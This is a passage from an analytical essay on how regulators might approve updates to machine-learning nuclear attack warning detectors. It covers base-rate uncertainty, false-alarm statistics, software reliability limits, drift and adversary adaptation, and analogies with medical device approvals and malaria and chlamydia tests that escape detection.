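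*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) is the closest forerunner of the examples above. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck define probability as a degree of belief, which lets an analyst assign one to an attack that has never happened. But the evidence for that probability may be so thin that it is "fuzzy". They therefore separate uncertainty about the event from uncertainty about its probability, and ask how much uncertainty about the probability should matter when a mistake could mean an accidental nuclear attack.

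The probability that an alarm is true could depend heavily on the assumed chance of attack. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual chance is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 and considers the two equally likely. An alarm supported by two largely independent sensors would be true 16 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second. The analyst should put the overall probability at about 91 percent, not at the 55 percent midpoint, because an alarm is more likely to occur if the higher figure is right. That follows from the assumptions, but a president who heard only "91 percent" would not know that it rested on two equally weighted guesses.

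Later models kept the same approach. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst who must either raise the alarm or wait for more signals, which may be correlated. In *Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated how often the United States or Russia might launch after a false alarm. They had no historical case of leaders facing a mistaken attack warning at the highest level during a US-Russian crisis, so they treated every probability of a launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. That part of the model therefore contains no information about how leaders would behave.

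### Can anyone know the base rate?

Some specialists think all such numbers are meaningless. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes a dispute between Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, and Seth Baum, one of the researchers behind the 2013 model. Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate a frequency, so it makes no sense to turn one into a probability. Baum replied that this rules out only probabilities based on past frequencies, and that analysts can still use degrees of belief and update them. The Brookings commentators accept that people can update such beliefs but see no way to decide whose are right. They would rather ask which paths to war are possible and how to close them off.

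Strong evidence supports their point about disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of four million. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which cites that exercise, reports on three workshops where 36 experts judged hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia and China. For one of the China crises, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war spanned twenty orders of magnitude. Expertise made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was.

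One common remedy, which an essay for CNN (2022) recommends, is to break nuclear war into the steps that would lead to it and estimate the probability of each. The Carnegie workshops did this, and the experts still disagreed enormously, partly because small differences at each step multiply. But the exercise helped show what they disagreed about.

Nobody can supply the single number that Bayes' rule seems to need, as the objection says, but the rule also works with a range. The National Academies describe a method that starts with very wide bounds and narrows them until the remaining values are hard to rule out, though they note that analysts have not yet tested it widely.

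History gives a rough upper bound on the chance of attack. Intercontinental missiles entered service around 1960, and nobody has fired them at North America since. If the chance of attack had averaged more than about 4.5 percent a year, such a long period without one would have been unlikely. The record gives no lower bound, because we would also expect to have seen no attacks if the chance were one in a million.

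A lower figure has to come from surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converts several into annual rates, from about 0.05 to 2.2 percent. The highest comes from a 2005 survey about a nuclear attack anywhere, and the lowest from a 2022 survey of skilled forecasters about nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity. A war on that scale would very probably include missiles aimed at North America, and such missiles would count as a nuclear attack, so the figure for attack warning should lie between the two if both groups judged well. The table adds a lower value in case they were too pessimistic.

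| Assumed chance of attack per year | First detector alone | Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 10 | Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 1 in 2,000 (lowest survey) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 16% | 95% |
| 1 in 45 (highest survey) | 4% | 30% | 98% |

In an ordinary year, an alarm from the first detector alone is probably false at every base rate in the table. The same is true when a second sensor that shares many of the first one's errors confirms the alarm. When two largely independent sensors agree, the chance that the alarm is real ranges from 16 to 98 percent, so the dispute over the base rate matters in this case.

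The near-zero chance of attack matters less for approving an update. Whatever that chance is, the radar's confirmation multiplies the odds of attack by 1,000 in one case and by ten in the other. Regulators could limit how often both sensors may raise the same false alarm, which doesn't require estimating the chance of nuclear war. They could not sensibly require that an alarm be true with a certain probability, since nobody could show that a new model met the requirement.

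## How much evidence about false alarms survives an update?

North America has never come under nuclear attack, so regulators can't set a testable limit on how often a warning detector misses one. False alarms can happen on any day, and crews investigate them, so regulators might instead limit false alarms and let engineers release any retrained model that stays below the limit. Whether this would work depends on how rare false alarms have to be and how much of the old model's record still applies to the new one.

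### The rule of three

Suppose a detector gives false alarms at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year. The chance that it gives none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*). After a long quiet period, a high rate becomes hard to believe. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would have made the quiet period less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate left is the one for which

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

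Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3 percent.

Ten years without a false alarm show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Showing that it is below one per century takes 300 years without a false alarm, or about 474 years if one occurs. Even one per century is a lenient target, because in the earlier example an alarm from a single detector had an even chance of being true only if false alarms came once in 1,000 years. Showing that rate would take 3,000 years without one.

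A hospital alarm in use at 1,000 beds gains 300 years of experience in less than four months. There is only one strategic warning system, so it gains only one year of experience per year.

The bound of 3/*T* is also easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. Suppose the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the detector has run for ten years without a false alarm. An officer who took the bound of 0.3 false alarms a year as the actual rate would conclude that an alarm had a 0.3 percent chance of being true. If the actual rate were one false alarm per century, the chance would be 9 percent, and the cautious bound would have made the officer too ready to dismiss a real attack.

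### The same problem in aircraft software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

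One false alarm per century, or about one per 900,000 hours, is a much easier target. Butler and Finelli class it as moderate reliability. But the most useful limit for attack warning would be on false alarms that both the satellite and the radar support. In the earlier example with largely independent sensors, these came once in 1,900 years. That rate falls under "ultrareliability" on their scale, and showing it directly would take about 5,700 years without such an alarm.

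They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one test program, they calculated that finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

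*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. If a program has run without failure for a time *t*, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for another *t* before failing. After ten years without a false alarm, such an observer would give the warning detector an even chance of ten more, and a 1-in-11 chance of another hundred. An observer with good reasons to trust the detector could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons and little from the ten years.

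Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. To be confident that a fix introduced no new fault, engineers have to run the changed program for a long time without seeing a failure.

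Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in a follow-up, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, that the limit on the claims anyone can support depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about systems of that kind. They rejected some readers' interpretation of the original paper, that nobody can ever support a claim better than about 1 in 10,000.

### What does a new version inherit?

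If the old version's record counts for nothing, engineers must start collecting evidence again after every update. A model retrained twice a year would never have more than six months of its own record. Even if no version raised a false alarm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of six false alarms a year.

That seems too harsh, since the new version is usually a modest revision of the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much credit the old version's record justifies. Their typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with one believed to be at least as good. They note that FDA's 510(k) route, which tests for substantial equivalence, relies on an informal version of the same belief.

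Let *p* be the old version's chance of failure in one trial, and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. A cautious assessor has to allow that a worse version might fail every time. The highest expected chance of failure is then

*cp* + (1 − *c*)

Suppose the old warning model has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any year, with each year counted as one trial. The formula gives the first column of results below. The other two columns use the same model but update the assessor's beliefs after years in service without a false alarm.

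| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Before service | After 1 clean year | After 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 18% | 3.6% |

When an engineer is 90 percent sure of an update, in the worst case the expected chance of a false alarm on the first day is eleven times as high as the old version's. A year without false alarms removes much of that increase. The 50 percent row is also plausible, because Littlewood and colleagues suggest that figure as a cautious choice when a programmer has just fixed a bug.

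No entry in the table falls below 1 percent. However long the new version runs without a false alarm, a cautious assessor can conclude only that it is as good as the old one, unless there was already reason to think the old one's rate was well below 1 percent. The table also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the old version's rate as known exactly, which it would not be for a real warning system.

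Even if an assessor is completely sure that the new version is better, using everything believed about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one and then updating on the new version's clean years gives results that are too optimistic. Littlewood and colleagues prove this, although the method sounds conservative. If the old version was very good, a new version that is no worse may be only just as good, so clean years should improve the estimate more slowly than they do under this method.

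Credit carries over in this model only if both versions do the same job in the same conditions, and the assessor can defend the value of *c*. Attack warning could easily fail the requirement for the same conditions. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new conditions would be no more demanding, and its first flight failed in 1996. A warning model moved to a new generation of satellites would be in a similar position, even if nobody had retrained it.

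*c* is harder to defend for a learned model than for a repaired program. A programmer who changes one line can often say which outputs the change might affect, whereas retraining can shift many judgments at once. A non-inferiority test gives some support for a high *c*, but only for the kinds of event in the test.

### Replaying the archive

Engineers do not have to wait years to gather new evidence about false alarms after an update. Their best option is to run the new version on sensor data that the military has already recorded. Any report of a nuclear attack on North America in the archive is false, so the ground truth is unusually good and no panel of specialists has to decide it. At 100 times normal speed, thirty years of data would take less than four months to replay, and several computers could share the work.

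After thirty years without a false alarm, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.1 a year, or one false alarm per decade. The next table shows how often versions with different true rates would produce no false alarms.

| True rate of false alarms | Chance of 30 clean years | Chance of 300 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1 per decade | 5% | Practically none |
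| 1 per 30 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 per century | 74% | 5% |
| 1 per 1,000 years | 97% | 74% |

Any approval scheme should require replay, because it would almost certainly stop an update that gives a false alarm every year. But a version that gives one false alarm in 30 years has a better than one-in-three chance of passing, so replay can't distinguish an adequate version from a very good one.

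These figures also hold only for the conditions in the archive. A thirty-year archive would come partly from satellites that the Space Force has just retired, and it would hold hardly any data from the newest ones. The archive contains no nuclear crisis with damaged radars. Neighboring hours of data share the same sun and weather, so they are not independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can do without assuming independence, but no statistical method can supply data from conditions that the sensors never recorded.

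Replay tests the model, but some false alarms start elsewhere. The 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack that entered the live system, and the June 1980 alarms apparently came from a failed chip. Even a perfect replay would not have revealed either problem. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point in their 2011 article. Now that fast computers let engineers simulate very long tests easily, more of the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the program that decides whether each answer is right.

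Reusing the archive is another problem. Engineers would want to train on it, especially on its rare false alarms, and a model trained on those cases will probably pass a test that includes them. If they kept back a fresh part of the archive to test each of ten updates, each test would have three years of data. A test with no false alarms would then put an upper bound of one a year on the false alarm rate.

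### Ten small losses

An approval scheme has to work for a long series of updates. Suppose the scheme allows each new version to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. Ten updates could each pass and together lower a detector's sensitivity from 95 percent to 75 percent. It would then miss one launch in four instead of one in twenty.

Statisticians who work on drug trials call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested whether it would affect machine-learning medical devices. The study simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing new models and compared several rules for approving them. Under each rule that used a test, a new model had to be better on sensitivity or on false alarms, and no more than five points worse on the other.

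In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. Any single proposal looked like a reasonable trade, but because the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse, both slowly declined. The simulation ran for 200 rounds, with at least 200 new cases in each, and the researchers repeated it 50 times. In a second simulation, the models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

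| Rule for approving updates | Final sensitivity, deteriorating models | Final sensitivity, alternating models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version, with stricter error control | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When the models were deteriorating, testing against the latest version let through about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell by seven points and the false alarm rate rose by nearly seven. Testing against the original prevented almost all of this decline. That rule did badly in the second simulation, because the original was poor and a model could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. FDA's request that makers compare each update with both the original and the most recent version therefore makes sense, and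 it resembles the last row of the table.

Comparing an updated model with the original caps the total loss, but only if the original can still run on today's data and the test includes enough cases with known answers. Neither condition is guaranteed in attack warning. A model built for retired satellites may be unable to process data from new ones, or may perform so poorly on those data that outperforming it means little.

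False alarms are also too rare for a tight comparison. Suppose the original version gives one every two years and each update is allowed to raise the rate by 10 percent. After ten updates the rate could be 2.6 times as high, or 1.3 a year. To enforce a 10 percent margin against the original, with an 80 percent chance of passing an equally good version, testers would need about 1,700 false alarms from each version, which would take roughly 3,450 years. Ruling out even a doubling would take about 65 years of data for each version. Replaying the same archive through both versions would reduce these figures if they made many of the same mistakes, but hardly enough to make the 10 percent test practical.

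Conditions must also stay reasonably stable. Feng and colleagues ran a further simulation in which the ranking of the models changed over time, so a bad update could look good when it was tested. Even under their stricter rule, sensitivity ended at 63 percent, whereas it would have ended at 77 percent if the original model had never been updated. They suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

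*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for gradually changing conditions. The method learns from incoming data how readily to approve updates, and it may decline to make a prediction when no version seems trustworthy. The average loss then stays close to the loss from declining. This works if a doctor can take over. In attack warning, declining might be acceptable if the older rule-based software took over at once, but a detector that declined to judge during an attack would in effect have missed it. The method also needs correctly labeled data from current conditions at every step.

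### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that countries could agree on a numerical limit for the whole nuclear command system, keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Their precedent comes from civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They argue that a promise to keep humans in control does not indicate how likely an accident is, and that a numerical limit would apply to any technology.

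By the rule of three, a direct demonstration would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan propose to calculate the risk with an event tree instead. The tree starts with an initial fault, such as an AI system reporting a threat that isn't there. Each branch gives the probability that a safeguard, such as another system or an operator who checks the source data, fails to catch the fault. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the risk from that fault, and adding the risks from all the initial faults gives the total.

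Suppose a false alarm occurs once every two years and each of three safeguards fails once in 200 times. If the failures are independent, the risk of an accidental launch is 0.5 / 200³, or 1 in 16 million a year, which meets the ceiling. The evidence also looks obtainable, since 600 successful trials in a row for each safeguard would support a failure rate of 1 in 200.

If whatever defeats the first safeguard also makes the other two more likely to fail, so that each then fails one time in ten, the risk rises to 1 in 40,000 a year, 250 times the ceiling. A convincing false picture of an attack could well mislead both a computer and an operator in this way. Testing the safeguards separately might not reveal this increase in risk.

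Butler and Finelli showed how much the estimated failure rate depends on this assumption. They considered three separately written programs that vote on each answer, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. At one run a second, the chance of system failure in an hour would be about 1 in 100 million if the programs failed independently. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. To narrow that range, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In the best-known experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

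The last safeguard in the tree is a president's judgment, and nobody can run 600 realistic trials of that. British nuclear regulators faced a similar difficulty with safety-critical software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the regulators' guidelines in the early 1990s never let designers assume that such software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safeguards. A similar cap would be a sensible addition to the event tree, though it would not settle how often the safeguards fail together.

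Saltini and Pan concede that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes a similar case for software in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He accepts that measuring reliability is impractical for some systems, but argues that where it is possible, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. An event tree could show planners which safeguard has the weakest evidence, or that one arrangement is riskier than another under the same assumptions, but not whether a retrained detector had raised the total risk from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 5 million.

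The ceiling would also cover only one kind of error. A detector that never raised an alarm could not cause an accidental launch, so engineers under pressure to meet the limit could raise the alarm threshold. Littlewood and Strigini used an alarm system to show why "no worse than before" is often ambiguous. A new model may give fewer false alarms but miss more real events, and the risk is relatively easy to assess only if the new model imitates the old one almost perfectly. A ceiling on accidental launch would therefore need a matching limit on missed attacks, of which there are no recorded cases.

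## What if the enemy adapts to the detector?

Any test of a retrained model uses past cases to predict how the model will do on future ones. That prediction can go wrong because of drift, in which the cases change for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a satellite's sensor aging. It can also go wrong because of strategic adaptation, in which an opponent changes the cases in response to the detector, perhaps by choosing a kind of attack that the detector is bad at detecting.

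### What medical plans do about drift

Medical change control plans deal with drift quite thoroughly. Drift in the incoming data can trigger retraining, and the FDA asks makers how they will keep their data relevant as equipment, clinical practice and patients change. The test set should represent the device's intended patients and settings, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

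These measures work because drift shows up in ordinary use. A new scanner produces the new kind of image from its first day, so the maker can collect examples, add them to the test set in realistic proportions, and retrain.

An opponent can keep a new method of attack in reserve. The incoming data would then look the same as before, so nothing would trigger retraining. A representative test set is also hard to define. A device maker can measure the mix of patients in a hospital, but the opponent chooses the mix of attacks, and may base that choice on which version of the detector is in service.

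The FDA asks device makers which challenging cases and high-risk patient groups they will evaluate. Separate tests like these are closer to what attack warning needs, but someone has to know which cases to include.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell drift from adaptation, as with Iran's move away from mass launches early in the 2026 war. Engineers would need to update a detector in either case, but if the change was adaptation, their update would give Iran a reason to change again.

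### An update that helps the attacker

Suppose a detector faces two types of attack, and an update changes its sensitivity as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type A | 99% | 99.5% |
| Attack type B | 60% | 40% |
| Score on a test set of type A only | 99% | 99.5% |
| Result against an attacker who picks the weaker type | 60% | 40% |

If the test includes only type A cases, the update passes because it is slightly better at detecting them. But an attacker who can use type B, and knows the update is worse at detecting it, now has a 60 percent chance of going undetected, up from 40 percent.

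Adding a few type B cases to the test set may not help. If a share *q* of the cases is type B, the old version scores 99 − 39*q* percent overall and the new one scores 99.5 − 59.5*q* percent, so the new version scores higher as long as *q* is below about 2.4 percent. Ignoring sampling error, it could pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin even if about 27 percent of the cases were type B. With a ten-point margin, like the one for Fibresolve, it could pass even if half the cases were type B.

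Worst-case evaluation avoids this by scoring each version on the type it handles worst. The old version would score 60 and the new one 40, so the update would fail. A medical plan could do much the same by setting separate acceptance criteria for each group of patients.

Worst-case evaluation needs a lot of data. Suppose testers list ten types of attack and want to show a sensitivity of at least 95 percent on each. As calculated earlier, this takes 59 detections in a row per type. A detector with a true sensitivity of 99 percent on every type has a 55 percent chance of passing for any one type, but only a 0.3 percent chance of passing for all ten. Larger samples that allow a few misses would make the test fairer, but testers would need such a sample for every type, including types nobody has ever used.

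The quickest way to improve the detector's score on type B attacks is to lower the alarm threshold, but real attacks are so rare that nearly all of the extra alarms will be false. Engineers can also keep thinking of new types of attack, some very unlikely, and somebody has to guess what the opponent might do to decide which ones are worth guarding against.

### When is it worth switching?

One answer is to weight each type of attack by how likely intelligence analysts think it is, but updating the detector can change those likelihoods if the enemy adapts. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Typically, one side sets a rule for sorting people or things, and those affected then change what they can, with some effort, to get a better result. A loan applicant might move money between accounts to raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. The designer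 should judge the rule by how well it works after people have responded to it.

In the same example, suppose going undetected is worth 100 points to the attacker, and type B costs 50 points more than type A because it needs a new missile. Under the old version, switching to type B raises the chance of going undetected from 1 to 40 percent. That gain is worth only 39 points, so the attacker stays with type A and the detector catches 99 percent of attacks. Under the new version, switching raises the chance from 0.5 to 60 percent, a gain worth 59.5 points, so the attacker switches and the detector catches only 40 percent.

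The analysts were right that this attacker used type A, but the attacker did so only because the old version made type B a poor choice. They would have to re-estimate the likelihoods for each proposed update before its release.

Research on adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defense by someone who knows how it works, gives a further reason for caution. Security researchers have repeatedly used such attacks to break defenses for learned models, even when those defenses had done well against a fixed list of known attacks. In 2025 they did this to a number of published defenses meant to stop people from tricking language models.

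Those results probably overstate the danger for attack warning. Someone attacking a language model can often try thousands of inputs and see every answer. A foreign military can launch a test missile, but it doesn't see how the American detector responded, although it may learn something from public statements or spies. Physics also limits how much an attacker can change a missile's plume. Attackers therefore have much less room to adapt against plume detection than against attack assessment, where they decide how many missiles to fire, when, and in what order.

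An opponent might also tamper with the model itself. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that corrupted training data could lead to dangerous decisions because the systems are so opaque.

### How missile forces have responded to defenses

The best public evidence on how missile forces adapt comes from missile defense. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether the United States could stop a small North Korean attack. It says that civilian research typically deals with fixed problems, while missile defense faces "intelligent and adaptable human adversaries".

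Both superpowers built up arsenals of over 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. There were several reasons for this, but an important one was the fear that the other side's defenses might stop some of the missiles. More recent responses include new kinds of weapon:

- **Russia.** President Putin has announced gliding warheads, a larger missile that can carry many warheads, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, all designed to counter US missile defenses.
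- **China.** The Pentagon reported in 2019 that China's military justifies work on maneuvering warheads, decoys and jamming by the need to counter missile defenses. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glide vehicle that first went into orbit.
- **North Korea.** It tested maneuvering warheads on short-range missiles in 2019 and gliding warheads on longer-range ones from 2021. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, though South Korean video suggests that the test failed.

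This is good evidence that missile forces respond to defenses over several years. It is weaker evidence about warning, because an interceptor has to hit the warhead, while a warning satellite only has to detect the launch. A missile carrying decoys has much the same plume as one without them. But some of the new weapons do affect warning. A warhead that changes course makes it harder to work out where an attack is heading, and an underwater vehicle has no rocket plume.

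A country may also have good reasons not to evade warning in peacetime. If it relies on deterrence, it generally wants its rival to be sure that no attack is under way, because a nervous rival is more likely to launch by mistake. Evading the detector helps it mainly if it is planning a surprise attack. Such an attack may be very unlikely, but a warning system has to be ready for it.

The United States might not see the enemy adapt. In 1999, its intelligence agencies judged that countries like North Korea would probably have countermeasures to missile defense by the time they flight-tested their long-range missiles. The American Physical Society notes that some countermeasures might need a test flight, which other countries could observe, while others could be tested adequately on the ground, out of sight. A change control plan that waited for new kinds of data could miss the ones tested on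 the ground.

Preparing for every possible response tends to speed up the arms race. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy, so planners have to look 20 years ahead, and they tend to assume the worst because they would rather be overprepared than underprepared. Worst-case evaluation of a warning model carries less of this risk, because a better detector does not threaten anyone's missiles the way an interceptor does. But if engineers met their worst-case targets by accepting more false alarms, the other side would have good reason to worry.

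### What could the military publish?

The public summary FDA recommends for a change control plan covers four things, and an enemy could use each of them if the plan were for an attack warning system.

| Information | Use to a doctor | Use to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Learning what may soon work differently | Guessing what the current version does badly |
| Test methods | Judging how far to trust the results | Finding kinds of attack that the tests leave out |
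| Performance required for release | Knowing the minimum to expect | Learning what rate of misses the military accepts |
| How users will hear about updates | Knowing when to read new instructions | Working out which version is in service |

FDA also wants makers to tell users about known problems that an update has fixed. This is useful to doctors, but an enemy who saw such a list for an attack detector would learn the weaknesses of every copy that crews have not yet updated.

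Even in medicine, device makers may leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public disclosures. A similar exception for military secrets would cover most of a plan for attack warning. The public might learn that a plan exists and who approved it, but not whether the acceptance criteria were any good.

Designers of codes get around this by assuming that the enemy knows everything about a code except its key, which users can change whenever they like. A learned detector has no equivalent of a key. Engineers can retrain it, but the new version may well share many of the old one's weaknesses, particularly if they train it on similar data.

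A drawback of secrecy is that it keeps out independent critics, and missile defense shows how much they can find. In 1998 a panel commissioned by the Pentagon's own missile defense office and led by General Larry Welch concluded that the program was in a "rush to failure". In 2002 the White House ordered a national system to be ready by 2004, and officials exempted it from the usual rule that the military should test a weapon before buying it. Most of its interceptors went into service before any interceptor of the same design had passed an intercept test. In 2012 a National Academies study ordered by Congress found that the system had shortcomings even against modestly improved threats.

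Some of this criticism came from people with access to classified information. In 2010 Congress told the Pentagon to have JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, study how well the system could tell warheads from other objects. The Missile Defense Agency released an unclassified summary seven years later. JASON recommended giving laboratories and academic groups "full inside knowledge" of the relevant programs, so that they could criticize the programs, propose alternatives and act as a red team, a group that plays the enemy.

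This looks like the most promising way to review a warning detector. The enemy learns little, and the developers don't have to judge their own work. Unlike a fixed test set, a red team can also study each new version and look for its type B. But its members would be Americans guessing what a foreign military might do, and there would be few of them because they would all need security clearances.

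Officials also have to act on what reviewers find. The American Physical Society concludes that some of the problems these reviews raised have been addressed but not solved. Still, missile defense has more public oversight than its secrecy might suggest. Since 2002 Congress has required GAO to report annually on the Missile Defense Agency's progress, and the Pentagon's test office also publishes annual reports on the testing. Reviewers can evidently publish an unfavorable verdict without telling an enemy how to exploit the weaknesses they found.

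### Malaria parasites that escape the test

Some diseases adapt to the tests that detect them, and the comparison so far has left this out. Malaria is a serious example.

Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria, the deadliest form, look for a protein called HRP2 in the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for this protein, *pfhrp2*, so they don't produce it. Many tests also react to a similar protein, HRP3, so a parasite is most likely to escape detection if it has lost the genes for both proteins. Researchers first identified such parasites in patients in Peru in 2010.

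Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests in 2006. In 2014 its malaria program began receiving reports of patients who tested negative even though parasites were visible in their blood under a microscope. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* (Berhane, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tests had missed 41 of 50 confirmed falciparum cases at 12 health facilities. Investigators ruled out poor storage and staff mistakes.

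All ten batches of tests had passed a laboratory quality check before use, and tests that investigators sent back from the field passed again. The laboratory checked them against well-characterized reference samples, which presumably all contained parasites that still made the protein (type A in the earlier example).

The explanation came from a study of 50 infected patients at two hospitals in March 2016. An HRP2 test missed 31 of them, all of whom had parasites that had lost both genes. It detected the other 19, whose parasites still had *pfhrp2*. Eritrea changed its national testing policy the same year.

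Neighboring Ethiopia then carried out a much larger survey. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, report on 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities. Each person took two rapid tests, one of which could also detect a second falciparum protein. The researchers estimated that tests relying on HRP2 would miss 9.7 percent of falciparum cases because of the lost gene, ranging from 1.1 percent in Gambella to 14.9 percent in Tigray. The World Health Organization advises countries to change their tests once the share missed for this reason passes 5 percent.

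Parasites without *pfhrp2* had nearly identical DNA next to the missing gene, which suggests they had spread recently from a single ancestor. Feleke and colleagues think the testing policy probably drove their spread. Patients who tested negative got no treatment, so their parasites survived to infect other people.

The tests are probably not the only cause, though. Parasites that lack these genes are also common in South America, where doctors never relied much on rapid tests to decide on treatment. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that such parasites were circulating in Ethiopia in 2009, before HRP2 tests were widely used there. The tests seem to have favored a variant that already existed.

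The problem persists more than a decade after Eritrea's first reports. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* covers 148 people with suspected malaria in Mizan Aman, Ethiopia. DNA tests found falciparum parasites in 29 of them, and the rapid test had missed 26 of those. The parasites had lost both genes in 27 of the infections. Low numbers of parasites may explain some of the misses, and one small study can't establish a rate for the whole country. The tests are also hard to replace because the main alternative protein is harder to detect reliably.

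### The Swedish chlamydia variant

A new variant of chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, escaped detection in Sweden in a similar way. Tests made by Abbott and Roche, which together accounted for about 65 percent of the country's chlamydia testing, both looked for the same stretch of DNA on a small ring that the bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. The variant had lost 377 letters of DNA there, so neither test could detect it.

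Recorded chlamydia cases in Halland County unexpectedly fell by 25 percent. According to *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*, two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, then ran samples through the county's usual test and another that looked for a different gene. Thirteen percent of the samples were positive only on the second test. The researchers reported this in *A variant of Chlamydia trachomatis with deletion in cryptic plasmid* (2006).

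Sweden also had a natural comparison, because some counties used a test from a third company, Becton Dickinson, that could detect the variant. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year.

| Tests in use | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
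| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

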